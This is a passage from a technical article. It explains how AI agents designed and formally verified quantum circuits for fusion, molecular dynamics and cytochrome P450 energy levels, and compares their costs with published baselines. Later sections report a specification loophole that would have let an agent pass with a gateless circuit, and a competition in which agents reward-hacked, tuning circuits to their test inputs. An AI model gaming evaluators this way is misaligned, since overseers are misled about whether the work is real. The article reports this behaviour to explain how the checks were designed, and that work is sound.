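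P is the sum of 218 momenta. The agents' earlier real-space circuits computed P before each of the two shifts and erased it afterwards, so they performed this addition four times per walk step, which used about a fifth of the T gates. The final circuit keeps P from one step to the next. It uses P for the first shift, clears it before the Fourier transform, rebuilds it after the forces have acted and uses it for the shift back. The next step can start with the same value because the operations in between do not change the total momentum.

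This leaves two sums per step instead of four and reduces the T gates per step by 10 per cent. Each component of P needs 14 bits, so storing all three takes 42 qubits, about 1 per cent of the circuit's total.

### The saving and the baseline

The agents' walk step uses more resources than the earlier one, but the circuit needs far fewer steps. These figures are averages over the 500 runs.

| | Baseline | Agents' circuit | Change |
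|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30 times fewer |
| Walk steps per run | 9.60 million | 747,000 | 12.8 times fewer |
| T gates per walk step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42 times more |
| T gates per run | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 times fewer |
| Spacetime cost per run | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times lower |

Both designs use 3,948 qubits to store the particles, so the whole reduction comes from the ancillas, which fall from 1,702 to 390. The 390 include a common workspace of 213 qubits that every subroutine borrows and returns clean. Two agent teams, with suggestions from a third, reduced a shared register for this purpose from 288 qubits to 231 over five successively better circuits, and later circuits reduced it further.

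Shirobokov and colleagues recalculated the baseline using the number of qubits, the 24,980 Toffoli gates per walk step and λ from the 2024 journal version of the earlier paper. They used that paper's formula for the number of walk steps, added up the gates over the 500 runs and counted four T gates per Toffoli. The total is 1.20 × 10¹⁴ Toffoli gates, or 2.40 × 10¹¹ per run.

The 2023 preprint gives a far higher total for the same 500 runs, 1.99 × 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates. Its formula for the number of steps has an extra factor of 2, but even with that factor, the preprint's values for λ and the number of Toffoli gates per step give a total of only about 2.4 × 10¹⁴. If the printed total were the baseline, the agents' circuit would appear to need nearly 20,000 times fewer Toffoli gates.

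The preprint also estimates that product formulas would need 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates on 6,170 qubits, about 150 times as many gates as the agents' circuit. That estimate relies on an error constant that Rubin and colleagues measured in simulations of two to four particles and then applied to 218 electrons. The comparison with the recalculated baseline is therefore the strictest of the three.

The baseline still uses the walk step from the 2024 paper, so a version of that step with fewer Toffoli gates would narrow the gap. Rubin and colleagues did not expect much improvement. By their formula, swapping the interacting particles into a working register and back takes about two-thirds of the step's Toffoli gates, and they thought this count was unlikely to fall within the same protocol and representation. Even if the swaps needed no Toffoli gates, the agents' circuit would keep about a fourfold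 advantage, because most of its reduction in gates comes from the smaller λ.

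## Dynamics of a light-sensitive molecule

In the next simulation every nucleus moves, whereas the protons in the fusion problem stay fixed. The circuit treats both nuclei and electrons as quantum particles. The molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, has 47 nuclei and 187 electrons. Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues presented the problem in *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026). They based the molecule on compounds that chemists have proposed for harvesting solar energy, in which light triggers a linked transfer of electrons and protons.

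Most calculations in chemistry rely on the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the electrons adjust almost at once when the nuclei move. A chemist can therefore hold the nuclei fixed, calculate the energy of the electrons, and repeat this for other arrangements of the nuclei. The results form an energy surface that determines how the nuclei move.

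This fails once the molecule has absorbed light. Several electronic states can then have nearly the same energy, and a small movement of the nuclei can shift the electrons from one to another. The molecule can also be in a superposition of two electronic states, with the nuclei moving differently in each, so no single surface describes it. The protons are also light enough to tunnel through energy barriers that a classical particle could not cross. Shirobokov and colleagues note that methods that treat the nuclei as classical particles have difficulty with both effects, while the work of an exact calculation on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the size of the molecule.

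The circuit simulates one femtosecond, which is too short for a whole reaction. *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Eklund et al., 2026) allows 30 femtoseconds for a single run in which light breaks a molecule apart. The number of gates grows in proportion to the simulated time, so simulating this molecule for 30 femtoseconds would take about 3 × 10¹² T gates.

### What the theorem covers

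The circuit stores positions, whereas the fusion circuit stores momenta. Each coordinate is a whole number from −128 to 127 in a box 44 ångströms (4.4 nanometres) wide, so one grid step is about 0.17 ångströms. The energy of two charges grows without limit as they approach each other, so the specification caps it by setting minimum distances. An electron counts as at least one step from any other particle, and two nuclei count as at least √8 steps (about 0.49 ångströms) apart. Nuclei rarely get that close, since even the bond in a hydrogen molecule is 0.74 ångströms long.

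The cap is more of a problem for electrons. Pocrnic and colleagues state that the grid must be fine enough that particles almost never come within one grid step of each other. But a lone electron in the innermost orbital of an oxygen nucleus has about an 89 per cent chance of being within one step of the nucleus. The energy operator H in the theorem is therefore a crude model of the inner electrons, however accurately the circuit simulates H.

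For this H, the agents had to prove the same inequality as in the fusion problem. Up to an overall phase φ, the output of the circuit's unitary map W may differ by at most 0.01 from e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩ with clean ancillas, where t is one femtosecond. This limit must hold for every state |ψ⟩ of the 5,616 qubits that store the particles, including physically impossible states that are not antisymmetric. Shirobokov and colleagues chose this condition to match the earlier work. It makes the theorem stronger than a chemist needs, and it prevented the agents from using the exclusion principle to lower λ, as they did for fusion.

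### The error left in the ancillas

The inequality also counts any failure to clean the ancillas, which the earlier criterion ignored. The output of W has one part in which every ancilla is back in |0⟩, written A|ψ⟩|0…0⟩, and another part, |ψ⊥⟩, in which at least one ancilla is not. These parts are at right angles to each other, so their errors combine as in Pythagoras' theorem:

(total error)² = ‖A|ψ⟩ − e^(iφ)e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩‖² + ‖|ψ⊥⟩‖².

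Pocrnic and colleagues require only the first length on the right to be at most 0.01. A limit on the second follows from how they divide up their error. Most sources of error amount to simulating a slightly wrong energy operator, which still preserves the length of the state. The exception is cutting off the sum of Bessel terms in signal processing, for which they allow an error of 0.01/12.95, or about 0.00077.

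The length of A|ψ⟩ is therefore at least 1 − 0.00077, and its square is at least about 1 − 0.00154. Since W preserves the total length, the squared length of |ψ⊥⟩ is at most 0.00154. The total error is then guaranteed only to be at most

√(0.01² + 0.00154) ≈ 0.041,

about four times the new limit. The true error may be smaller.

The earlier design would need only slightly more gates to meet the stricter standard, so the difference in standards has almost no effect on the comparison between the two circuits. Reducing the cut-off error to 0.00001 would add about 300 walk steps to the existing 8.9 million. The other errors would also have to shrink slightly, but Pocrnic and colleagues calculate that even a total error a billion times smaller would need only about 1.5 times as many Toffoli gates.

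### Three changes to the walk step

The earlier walk step uses about 90,000 T gates, and the agents' step uses about 30,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from three changes.

**Copying coordinates.** A walk step contains a superposition over pairs of particles and must apply the electrical force to the pair selected in each branch. The earlier design swaps the selected particles into two fixed registers, applies the force there and swaps them back. Both swaps need Toffoli gates because the particles' own data has moved.

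The agents' circuit instead copies the selected coordinates into ancillas and leaves the originals in place. It can then erase the copies by measurement, using the originals to correct any change of sign. Copying takes 24,194 T gates and erasing takes 908, compared with about 46,800 for the swaps. This change reduced spacetime cost by 34 per cent, the largest single reduction of the search.

**Sampling 1/r.** The energy of two charges is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The circuit can easily calculate r² by subtracting coordinates, squaring the differences and adding them, but calculating 1/r from r² normally requires a square root and a division.

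Pocrnic and colleagues avoid both with a register that holds an equal superposition of the whole numbers m from 0 to M − 1. A branch gets the sign +1 if m²r² < M². Otherwise, it gets +1 if m is even and −1 if m is odd. When the distance r is four grid steps, for instance, a quarter of the branches pass the test and get +1, and the signs of the rest cancel in pairs, so the average sign is 1/4. The test requires multiplying m² by r², which takes many gates because m has 30 bits.

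The agents' circuit needs no such multiplication. It divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each by a cubic Bernstein polynomial,

w₀(1 − u)³ + 3w₁u(1 − u)² + 3w₂u²(1 − u) + w₃u³,

where u is the position within the interval, from 0 to 1. The factors multiplying w₀ to w₃ are the probabilities that none, one, two or three of three random numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than u. The circuit therefore compares u with three ancilla registers in equal superposition, counts how many are smaller, and looks up the corresponding coefficient. Averaging over the branches gives the polynomial.

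For example, an interval from r² = 64 to r² = 128 could have the coefficients 0.125, 0.1042, 0.0958 and 0.0884. At the midpoint, the four counts have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the average coefficient is 0.1016, while the exact value of 1/√96 is 0.1021. Narrower intervals reduce the error. The circuit uses a table of 512 coefficients, enough for 128 intervals. This part of the step takes 3,060 T gates instead of about 19,800.

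A carbon nucleus attracts an electron six times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus, so the walk step must give carbon six times the weight. The earlier design uses lookup tables and extra rounds of amplification to prepare a superposition with unequal weights. The agents' circuit prepares an equal superposition and uses reversible Boolean logic to assign six branches to each carbon nucleus, one to each hydrogen, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. It then applies the force of a unit charge in every branch. Using the same method for all the other weights reduces preparation from about 22,500 T gates to 1,256.

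Human researchers had already published parts of this design. Shirobokov and colleagues credit *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulations of Chemistry in First Quantization* (Su and colleagues, 2021) with copying and clearing momentum bits and with using logic to assign charges for fixed nuclei. Eklund and colleagues had proposed assigning charges the same way for moving nuclei. The sampling method for Bernstein polynomials comes from work on simulating random processes by computer.

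### Rotations that nobody has written down

The Lean proof leaves part of the circuit unspecified. Signal processing rotates an extra qubit between walk steps, and this circuit needs 3,326,848 such rotations. A designer would normally calculate the angles and then find a sequence of Clifford and T gates to approximate each rotation. The Lean proof shows that suitable angles and sequences exist but doesn't provide them.

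The theory of signal processing guarantees that angles exist for any suitable polynomial of the walk step, so the proof doesn't have to calculate them. It only has to show that such a polynomial approximates the time evolution closely enough. Mathematicians often prove in this way that something exists without finding it. For example, the equation x⁵ − x = 1 must have a solution between 1 and 2, because the left side rises continuously from 0 to 30, but this argument doesn't give the solution's value.

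For the gate sequences, the Lean proof adapts unitary mixing. The original method chooses at random among several short sequences whose errors largely cancel on average. The proof instead uses fixed choices from a finite table, and shows that these keep the error within the limit.

Lean accepts such definitions because the axiom of choice, one of its standard axioms, lets a user define an object from a proof that a suitable one exists. The external verifier, which re-checks submissions outside the agents' workspace, permits this axiom. The cost theorem is still exact because the proof allows 76 T gates per walk step for the rotations, whatever the correct angles are.

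In this case, a "verified circuit" is a fixed design for the walk step, together with a proof that the missing rotations can be filled in within the stated gate budget and error limit. Before a quantum computer could run it, someone would have to calculate the angles, choose the gate sequences and check that the finished list of gates meets the error limit. The proof guarantees that the gate budget is large enough for a solution to exist.

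Calculating the angles should be possible. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that the time required grows only polynomially with the number of angles, although nobody has done the calculation at this size. It could still be difficult. With 3.3 million angles, a method whose work grew with the square of their number would need about 10¹³ basic operations, which an ordinary computer can manage, but cubic growth would mean about 4 × 10¹⁹. Rounding errors can also build up. *Finding Angles for Quantum Signal Processing with Machine Precision* (2020) calls the calculation challenging and presents a method that is stable in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. In the paper's tests, the method handled evolution times at least a hundred times longer than earlier methods could.

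Nobody has calculated the angles for the earlier design either. It uses the same kind of signal processing with more walk steps, so it needs even more angles. The missing angles therefore do not favour the agents' circuit in the comparison.

### The saving and the baseline

Pocrnic and colleagues published an estimate of 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates on 6,198 qubits, a spacetime cost of 6.77 × 10¹⁵. Shirobokov and colleagues lowered this figure before using it as their baseline. The original formula for the number of walk steps was about (e/2)λt, or 1.36λt. Six months later, two of the same researchers used sharper inequalities for the Bessel functions to prove that slightly more than λt steps are enough (Pocrnic and Motlagh, 2026, *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation*).

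The result was not applied to this molecule, but it holds for the same construction. It reduces the number of steps from 12,136,779 to 8,930,416 without changing the steps themselves, so the baseline falls to 4.98 × 10¹⁵ and the agents' advantage falls from a factor of 11.2 to 8.22.

| | Baseline | Agents' circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 6,198 | 6,033 | 1.03 times fewer |
| λ, in hartrees | 216,000 | 80,450 | 2.7 times lower |
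| Walk steps | 8.93 million | 3.33 million | 2.7 times fewer |
| T gates per walk step | about 90,000 | about 30,200 | 3.0 times fewer |
| T gates in total | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 8.0 times fewer |
| Spacetime cost | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times lower |

The three changes to the walk step explain only the threefold saving per step. The rest of the advantage comes from the lower λ, and most of that difference seems to come from a unit mismatch. Pocrnic and colleagues' formula for λ reproduces their figure of 216,000 if the box is 44 Bohr radii wide, but they list the width as 44 ångströms, which is 83 Bohr radii. At that width, the grid steps are longer, the cap on each pair's energy is lower, and the formula gives about 103,000. Two of their smaller reactions show the same mismatch. Shirobokov and colleagues calculated the agents' λ for 44 ångströms but used the published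 value for the baseline. With a baseline λ of 103,000, the advantage would be a factor of about 3.9.

Another discrepancy favours the agents. The earlier paper's formula gives 23,300 Toffoli gates for swapping two particles in and out, but the paper lists only about 22,000 for the entire walk step. The published total appears to include only half of the swaps.

| Version of the baseline | λ, in hartrees | Toffoli gates per step | Cost relative to the agents' circuit |
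|---|---|---|---|
| Original published estimate | 216,000 | 22,500 | 11.2 |
| With the tighter bound on steps | 216,000 | 22,500 | 8.2 |
| Also with a box of 44 ångströms | 103,000 | 22,500 | 3.9 |
| Also with all the swaps | 103,000 | 34,100 | 5.9 |

With both corrections, the agents' circuit has about one-sixth the spacetime cost of the earlier design. The corrections don't affect the Lean theorem, because it certifies the cost of the agents' circuit but not that of the earlier design.

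## Energy levels of cytochrome P450

In the last of the five problems, the circuit has to find a molecule's energy levels instead of simulating its motion. The molecule is a model of the reactive centre of cytochrome P450.

Humans have 57 forms of cytochrome P450. *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450* (2022) reports that two of them metabolise more than 70 per cent of all drugs. The enzyme usually inserts an oxygen atom into a bond between carbon and hydrogen, which prepares the drug for further breakdown. A short-lived intermediate of the enzyme, called Compound I, carries out this reaction. It has an iron atom in the middle of a flat ring, with an oxygen atom on one side and a sulfur atom on the other. Knowing how Compound I reacts with a drug helps chemists predict how quickly the body will clear the drug and whether toxic by-products will form.

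Such predictions need accurate energies because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. Langkabel, Tarocco and colleagues (2026) calculate in *exa-dmrg* that, at body temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of ten. This error is about 2.2 millihartrees (thousandths of a hartree), so an error of 1 millihartree changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 2.8.

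Compound I also has several low-energy states that differ in the spins of their electrons. The quartet has three unpaired electrons with parallel spins, the doublet has one of those three spins reversed, and the sextet has five unpaired electrons with parallel spins. Goings and colleagues found the doublet only 0.02 kcal/mol below the quartet in a 43-orbital model, with the sextet 42.7 kcal/mol higher. Small changes in the surrounding protein can alter the order of the closest states, and approximate methods such as density functional theory disagree about that order.

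The circuit works on a larger model by Goings and colleagues, which has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals and leaves out the molecule's other orbitals. An orbital is a region that can hold up to two electrons of opposite spin. The circuit has a qubit for each combination of orbital and spin, whereas the fusion and molecule circuits have a register for each particle. Each qubit is 1 if an electron is there and 0 if not, so the electrons take 116 qubits.

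### Phase estimation

A state with a definite energy is called an eigenstate. Phase estimation finds its energy from the phase it gains in repeated walk steps, the same kind of unit as in the fusion circuit. Each step multiplies the eigenstate by e^(iφ), where the angle φ depends on the energy. The procedure has three stages:

1. The circuit prepares a phase register in a superposition of whole numbers n.
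2. It applies n walk steps in the branch with the number n, so that branch gains a phase of nφ.
3. An inverse quantum Fourier transform turns this regular advance of the phase into a number y, which the circuit measures.

For example, suppose φ is three-eighths of a turn and the phase register has three qubits. Leaving out whole turns, the phases in branches 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 3/8, 6/8 and 1/8 of a turn. The measurement gives y = 3. If φ lies between two multiples of an eighth, the result is random but usually one of the nearest values.

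More precision takes more walk steps. A phase error of δ takes about π/(2δ) steps, so halving the error doubles the length of the circuit. In the P450 problem, the energy and the angle are related by

E = B + Λ(1 + cos φ),

where B = −134.89 hartrees and Λ = 97.39 hartrees. B is a lower limit on the energy. It comes from writing H − B, where H is the energy operator, as a sum of squares, which can never be negative.

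A small change in φ changes E by Λ sin φ times as much. The energies of interest are less than 5 hartrees above B, where φ is about 162° and Λ sin φ is about 30 hartrees. At 90°, Λ sin φ would be 97 hartrees, and the same precision would take about three times as many steps. For an error of 0.001 hartrees, the number of steps is about π × 30.3/(2 × 0.001), or 47,600. The agents' circuit uses 47,487 because its proof uses a slightly tighter error bound.

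In practice, nobody can prepare the exact ground state, which is the eigenstate of lowest energy. If the circuit starts in a superposition of eigenstates, phase estimation selects one at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. If the ground state has a probability of 0.25, finding it would take four runs on average, and each run would have to prepare the starting state again. Like earlier estimates, the one by Shirobokov and colleagues covers a single run that starts in an eigenstate.

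### A circuit with no gates

The specification fixes how a program converts the measured y into an energy estimate:

Ê(y) = E_off + s·|cos(πy/2ᵇ)|.

Here b is the number of qubits in the phase register. The agents choose b, E_off and s along with the circuit, because different kinds of walk step need different values.

This freedom would have created a loophole if the specification had covered only the ground-state energy E₀. An agent could have set s to 0 and E_off to a number within 1 millihartree of E₀. Every run would then give the right answer, whatever the circuit did. The circuit would need no gates, so its spacetime cost would be 0. The agent might not even have had to calculate E₀. Unless the specification required explicit numbers, Lean would have accepted E_off defined as "the smallest eigenvalue of H", just as it accepted the uncalculated rotation angles in the molecule circuit.

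Shirobokov and colleagues closed this loophole by requiring the same circuit, with the same b, E_off and s, to work for every 63-electron eigenstate in an energy window. The window extends from E₀ to E_top = E₀ + Δ, where Δ is 0.1 hartrees. For an eigenstate with energy E, the condition is

average of [min(Ê, E_top) − min(E, E_top)]² ≤ ε²,

where ε is 0.001 hartrees and the average is over the random results y. For an eigenstate inside the window, the root-mean-square error must be at most 1 millihartree, with any estimate above E_top counted as E_top. For an eigenstate above the window, the estimate can be anything from E_top upwards, but it must not fall more than 1 millihartree below E_top in the same average sense.

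A constant estimate c now has to meet two conditions. The ground state requires c to be at most E₀ + ε. Any eigenstate above the window requires c to be at least E₀ + Δ − ε. Both can hold only if

E₀ + Δ − ε ≤ E₀ + ε, and so Δ ≤ 2ε = 2 millihartrees.

The actual window is 100 millihartrees wide, 50 times this limit. The best constant estimate, the middle of the window, would be off by 50 millihartrees at each end. Random guessing does no better, because if the estimates have the same distribution for every eigenstate, their root-mean-square distances from E₀ and E_top must add up to at least Δ. These distances therefore cannot both be 1 millihartree or less.

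The requirement for higher eigenstates also rules out less obvious shortcuts, such as a circuit that measures only the total spin and returns a stored energy for the doublet, quartet or sextet. This circuit would return the energy of the lowest doublet even for the many doublet states that lie far above the window.

The limit on the average squared error also restricts how often large errors can occur. If a run on the ground state returns E_top, the squared error is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the allowed average, so this can happen in at most one run in 10,000. An estimate one hartree too low can occur in at most one run in a million.

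### The other errors and the energy bound

The limit of 1 millihartree applies to the finished list of Clifford gates, T gates and measurements, so the proof must account for every approximation in the circuit. The circuit approximates the rotations that prepare the superposition of terms in H, so it encodes a slightly different energy operator. The proof shows that this operator differs from H by at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ hartrees on states with 63 electrons, and adds this bound to the error of phase estimation.

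The proof also needs an upper limit on E₀, because the factor Λ sin φ grows with energy across the window. A higher E₀ would give a larger error for the same number of walk steps, so the number of steps depends on how far the top of the window could be above B.

The average energy of any state is at least E₀, so a single good trial state is enough to set an upper limit on E₀. The agents used a quartet state made of 3,000 determinants, each of which is one way of assigning the electrons to the orbitals. About 5 × 10³² such assignments have the same total spin direction, but the limit holds even if the trial state isn't close to exact. Lean only has to check the trial state's average energy, which gives E₀ ≤ −130.1526 hartrees.

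The baseline's limit came from a single determinant and is 0.31 hartrees higher. The better limit reduces the number of walk steps by 3 per cent. It would do the same for the baseline, so this part of the saving does not depend on the agents' circuit design.

### One-hot registers

The largest saving comes from how the circuit supplies angles to its rotations. The energy operator is a sum of terms, many of which involve a mixture of the 58 orbitals, called an orbital vector. To apply such a term, the walk step uses 57 rotations to turn the mixture into a single orbital, acts on that orbital, and then reverses the rotations. Each orbital vector needs its own 57 angles.

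The baseline stores the choice of vector as a binary number and looks up the angles in a table. Each angle has 13 bits, and the circuit loads 19 angles at a time into a register of 19 × 13 = 247 qubits. It loads three batches for the forward rotations. The last batch is still in the register when the circuit starts to reverse the rotations, so it reloads only the other two, for a total of five lookups. Each lookup needs AND gates to match the binary number with the table's entries.

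The agents' circuit instead uses a one-hot register, in which the qubit for the chosen vector is 1 and all the others are 0. For example, suppose three vectors have the 3-bit angles 101, 011 and 110, and their qubits are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The three bits of the chosen angle are then

h₁ ⊕ h₃, h₂ ⊕ h₃ and h₁ ⊕ h₂.

If h₃ is 1, these give 110, the third angle. Controlled-NOT gates can compute every such XOR, so the circuit needs T gates to build the one-hot register but not to read angles from it.

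A one-hot register would need 319 qubits, one for each orbital vector the energy operator uses, which is more than the 247 qubits in the baseline's angle register. Caesura and colleagues considered one-hot registers in 2025, found them slightly worse for this reason, and suggested mixing one-hot and binary storage.

The agents developed this suggestion into a register of 145 qubits. Each qubit stands for a pair of vectors, so the register covers 290 vectors. One further qubit, s (unrelated to the constant s in the energy estimate), records which vector of the pair applies. A walk step applies terms of this kind twice, so the second application can handle the 29 vectors that the first leaves out.

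Selecting one vector from a pair could have required extra AND gates for every angle bit. The circuit avoids this by combining the selection with an AND gate that the baseline already uses to switch each bit on or off. Let q be the switch, and let M₀ and M₁ be the angle bits that the register gives for the first and second vector in the pair. M₀₁ is 1 if both bits are 1, and the circuit can compute it with controlled-NOTs because it is just another XOR of one-hot qubits. With β = qs and α = q ⊕ β, the circuit computes

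(α ⊕ M₁)(β ⊕ M₀) ⊕ M₀₁.

If q = 0, this is M₁M₀ ⊕ M₀₁, which is always 0. If q = 1, it equals M₀ when s = 0 and M₁ when s = 1. The formula takes one AND gate per bit, as before, plus one per rotation to compute β.

The circuit uses a similar one-hot register to look up the weights of the terms. Together, the two registers account for 96 per cent of the T gates saved per step.

| Part of a walk step | Baseline, T gates | Agents' circuit, T gates |
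|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Decoding the choice of term | 264 | 440 |
| Swapping spins | 928 | 464 |
| Preparing the outer weights | 1,032 | 598 |
| Preparing the inner weights | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

The saving in spin swaps comes from a separate change. Both designs apply the rotations only to the qubits for one spin, and the baseline swaps the other spin's qubits into their place when necessary. The only effect of swapping two qubits is to multiply the state (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2 by −1. The agents' circuit therefore calculates whether an odd number of the 58 pairs are in this state and applies one sign change. It uses each result for two rounds of swaps.

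About 96 per cent of the steps take 27,402 T gates each. During these steps, 11 of the 16 qubits in the phase register are not yet in use, so the circuit borrows them as workspace. During the final 127 steps, the whole phase register is in use, so the circuit has less workspace and each step takes 37,642 T gates.

### The saving and the baseline

| | Baseline | Agents' circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
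| Logical qubits | 481 | 333 | 1.44 times fewer |
| Walk steps | about 49,060 | 47,487 | 1.03 times fewer |
| T gates in total | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 1.72 times fewer |
| Spacetime cost | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times lower |

This is the smallest improvement among the four problems measured by spacetime cost, partly because Shirobokov and colleagues first halved the baseline. The best published estimate, by Guang Hao Low and colleagues in 2025, was 2.26 × 10¹², with 1,150 qubits. It covered only the ground state, and extending it to the whole energy window raised it to 2.28 × 10¹². Low also worked on the Google paper.

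The published calculation took the two ends of an energy gap from slightly different energy operators, which made the gap about 0.6 hartrees too wide. Correcting this and slightly adjusting the energy limit reduced the number of walk steps by about 6 per cent.

The larger reduction came from compiling the same walk step more efficiently. Storing angles in 13 bits instead of 15, loading them in batches and reusing idle qubits cut the qubit count from 1,150 to 481. The Toffoli count per step rose from 9,535 to 11,517, but the product of the two counts still fell by almost half. The agents' circuit would have had an advantage of about 5.2 over the original published estimate. If the baseline also used the agents' tighter limit on E₀, the advantage would fall from 2.49 to about 2.4.

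### What the fixed problem leaves out

The agents could not change the formula for the energy operator. Describing the forces between electrons in 58 orbitals takes 58⁴, or about 11 million, coefficients, many of them equal. Designers replace these coefficients with a compact approximation, called a factorization, and a better one can lower the number of gates considerably. *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* (2020) introduced one such method for the metal cluster in nitrogenase, the enzyme that converts nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Goings and colleagues compared three factorizations for P450 and found this method gave substantially shorter running times than the other two.

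Shirobokov and colleagues kept a later factorization from Low and colleagues unchanged, so that any improvement would come from the circuit and not from a better fit to the coefficients. The theorem therefore concerns the factorized operator and does not cover the factorization's own error. The researchers estimate this error at 0.28 millihartrees by comparing correlation energies from an approximate classical method.

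The allowed error is also too large to determine which of the two lowest spin states, the doublet or the quartet, has the lower energy. *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (Menczer, van Damme and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap between them at around 0.1 millihartrees in this model. Reducing the phase estimation error to that size would take ten times as many walk steps, about 475,000, and about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ T gates. Even that would barely be enough, and the factorization error could still exceed the gap. The circuit can separate both states from the sextet, which is about 75 millihartrees higher.

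A classical computer has already calculated these energies, so a quantum computer is not needed to find them. In 2022, Goings and colleagues considered a full calculation on the 58-orbital model beyond their capability. In 2024, Menczer and colleagues ran it on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which compresses a quantum state by limiting how much entanglement it stores. The compression introduced an error of about 0.01 millihartrees. The model is still useful for comparing quantum circuits because earlier estimates used it too.

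Determining which spin state is lowest in the real Compound I is harder. The model omits orbitals that let electrons avoid one another in many small ways, an effect called dynamic correlation. This effect's contribution to the energy is larger than the gap between the doublet and the quartet, so an exact answer for 58 orbitals can still put the two states in the wrong order. Menczer and colleagues call for larger models combined with a correction for the remaining correlation. Shirobokov and colleagues expect their circuit improvements to also apply to such models.

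Larger models may not be enough to give accurate energies. Langkabel and colleagues used DMRG on a 50-orbital model to calculate the barrier for P450's reaction with the blood thinner warfarin. They obtained 38.5 kcal/mol, too high to agree with experiment. They attribute the excess to missing dynamic correlation that larger models of this kind also cannot recover, and plan to estimate it with a separate classical method. A quantum calculation on the same kind of model would need a similar correction. Goings and colleagues had already warned that a model large enough to include dynamic correlation directly might be beyond both classical and quantum computers.

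## Other AI-designed quantum circuits and how they were checked

The Google circuits needed proofs because ordinary computers can't run most of them. In 2026, other teams used AI agents to design quantum circuits for arithmetic and for smaller compilation tasks, and most of these teams could check their circuits with methods faster than formal proof.

### Random tests for a hidden circuit

The kickmix tests that the Google agents used for the arcsine began as a way to keep a circuit secret. Bitcoin and many other systems protect private keys with elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could recover those keys with Shor's algorithm. Most of the attack consists of point additions, which combine two points on the curve into a third. For *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Google researchers designed more efficient circuits for point addition on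 secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, but withheld them to avoid helping attackers.

They released a simulator and two zero-knowledge proofs instead. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each proof shows that the researchers have a circuit with a given hash (a short fingerprint of a file), that the circuit stays within stated limits, and that it adds points correctly on 9,024 test inputs. One circuit has at most 2.7 million Toffoli or CCZ gates and 1,175 logical qubits. The other has at most 2.1 million such gates and 1,425 logical qubits.

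A random-number generator produces the test inputs from the circuit's hash. Changing a single gate changes the hash and therefore every input, so a designer cannot tailor a circuit to tests known in advance. A circuit that passes 9,024 tests has a failure rate below about 1 per cent, according to the formula of Khattar and colleagues.

The formula is strict because a designer can try many versions of a circuit. A circuit that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing all 9,024 tests, but its designer could keep adding gates that do nothing, getting new tests each time, until one version passed. Khattar and colleagues prevent this in their own competition by combining the hash with a secret number.

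AI agents worked on the problem in ecdsa.fail, a public competition built on the released simulator. More than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing. According to Khattar and colleagues, the participants' coding agents roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) cites the competition as a case of reward hacking, where a search exploits flaws in its evaluator. Some of the competition's approximate circuits were tuned to the inputs used to test them.

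A failure rate of 1 per cent could change the probability of a later measurement result by up to 20 percentage points, and an attack repeats the addition many times. But anyone can check a recovered private key against the public key, so a failed run wastes time but doesn't produce a false result.

Khattar and colleagues penalise such failures in their competition, which has a prize pool of $150,000. One task is to design a decoder for an optimisation algorithm whose candidate solutions an ordinary computer can check. The score is the decoder's resource use multiplied by a factor for the extra runs its failures would require. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent raises the score by 21 per cent, and a rate of 1 per cent raises it by 94 per cent. Even a perfect decoder's score rises by 19 per cent, because passing 102,400 tests cannot rule out a failure rate just under 0.09 per cent.

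### An evolutionary search with a failure budget

Gu and colleagues, from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum-computing company QuEra, used a similar check on a wider range of circuits. They chose eight tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. Anthropic says the specifications were written in plain language and came with an automated evaluator. The Google agents instead received each specification as a Lean file.

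The Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, describes how Claude Mythos 5 searched for circuits by writing Python programs that build them. An evaluator returned errors and a score, which was the number of Toffoli gates times the peak number of qubits, and the model revised its designs. The search followed several approaches at once and kept the promising candidates. The search for elliptic-curve point addition circuits ran for about 53 hours, and people contributed only the initial instructions and occasional requests to explore more widely.

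In seven tasks, the search found circuits with fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best published designs, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The eighth task was modular inversion, the main difficulty in point addition. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

The new circuit uses divsteps, a method that Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019 for ordinary computers. It finds the inverse through a long series of simple rounds, each taking one of several branches depending on the current values. A reversible circuit must be able to undo every round, so the obvious approach is to record which branch each round took. At one bit per round, the record alone would need 533 qubits for 533 rounds.

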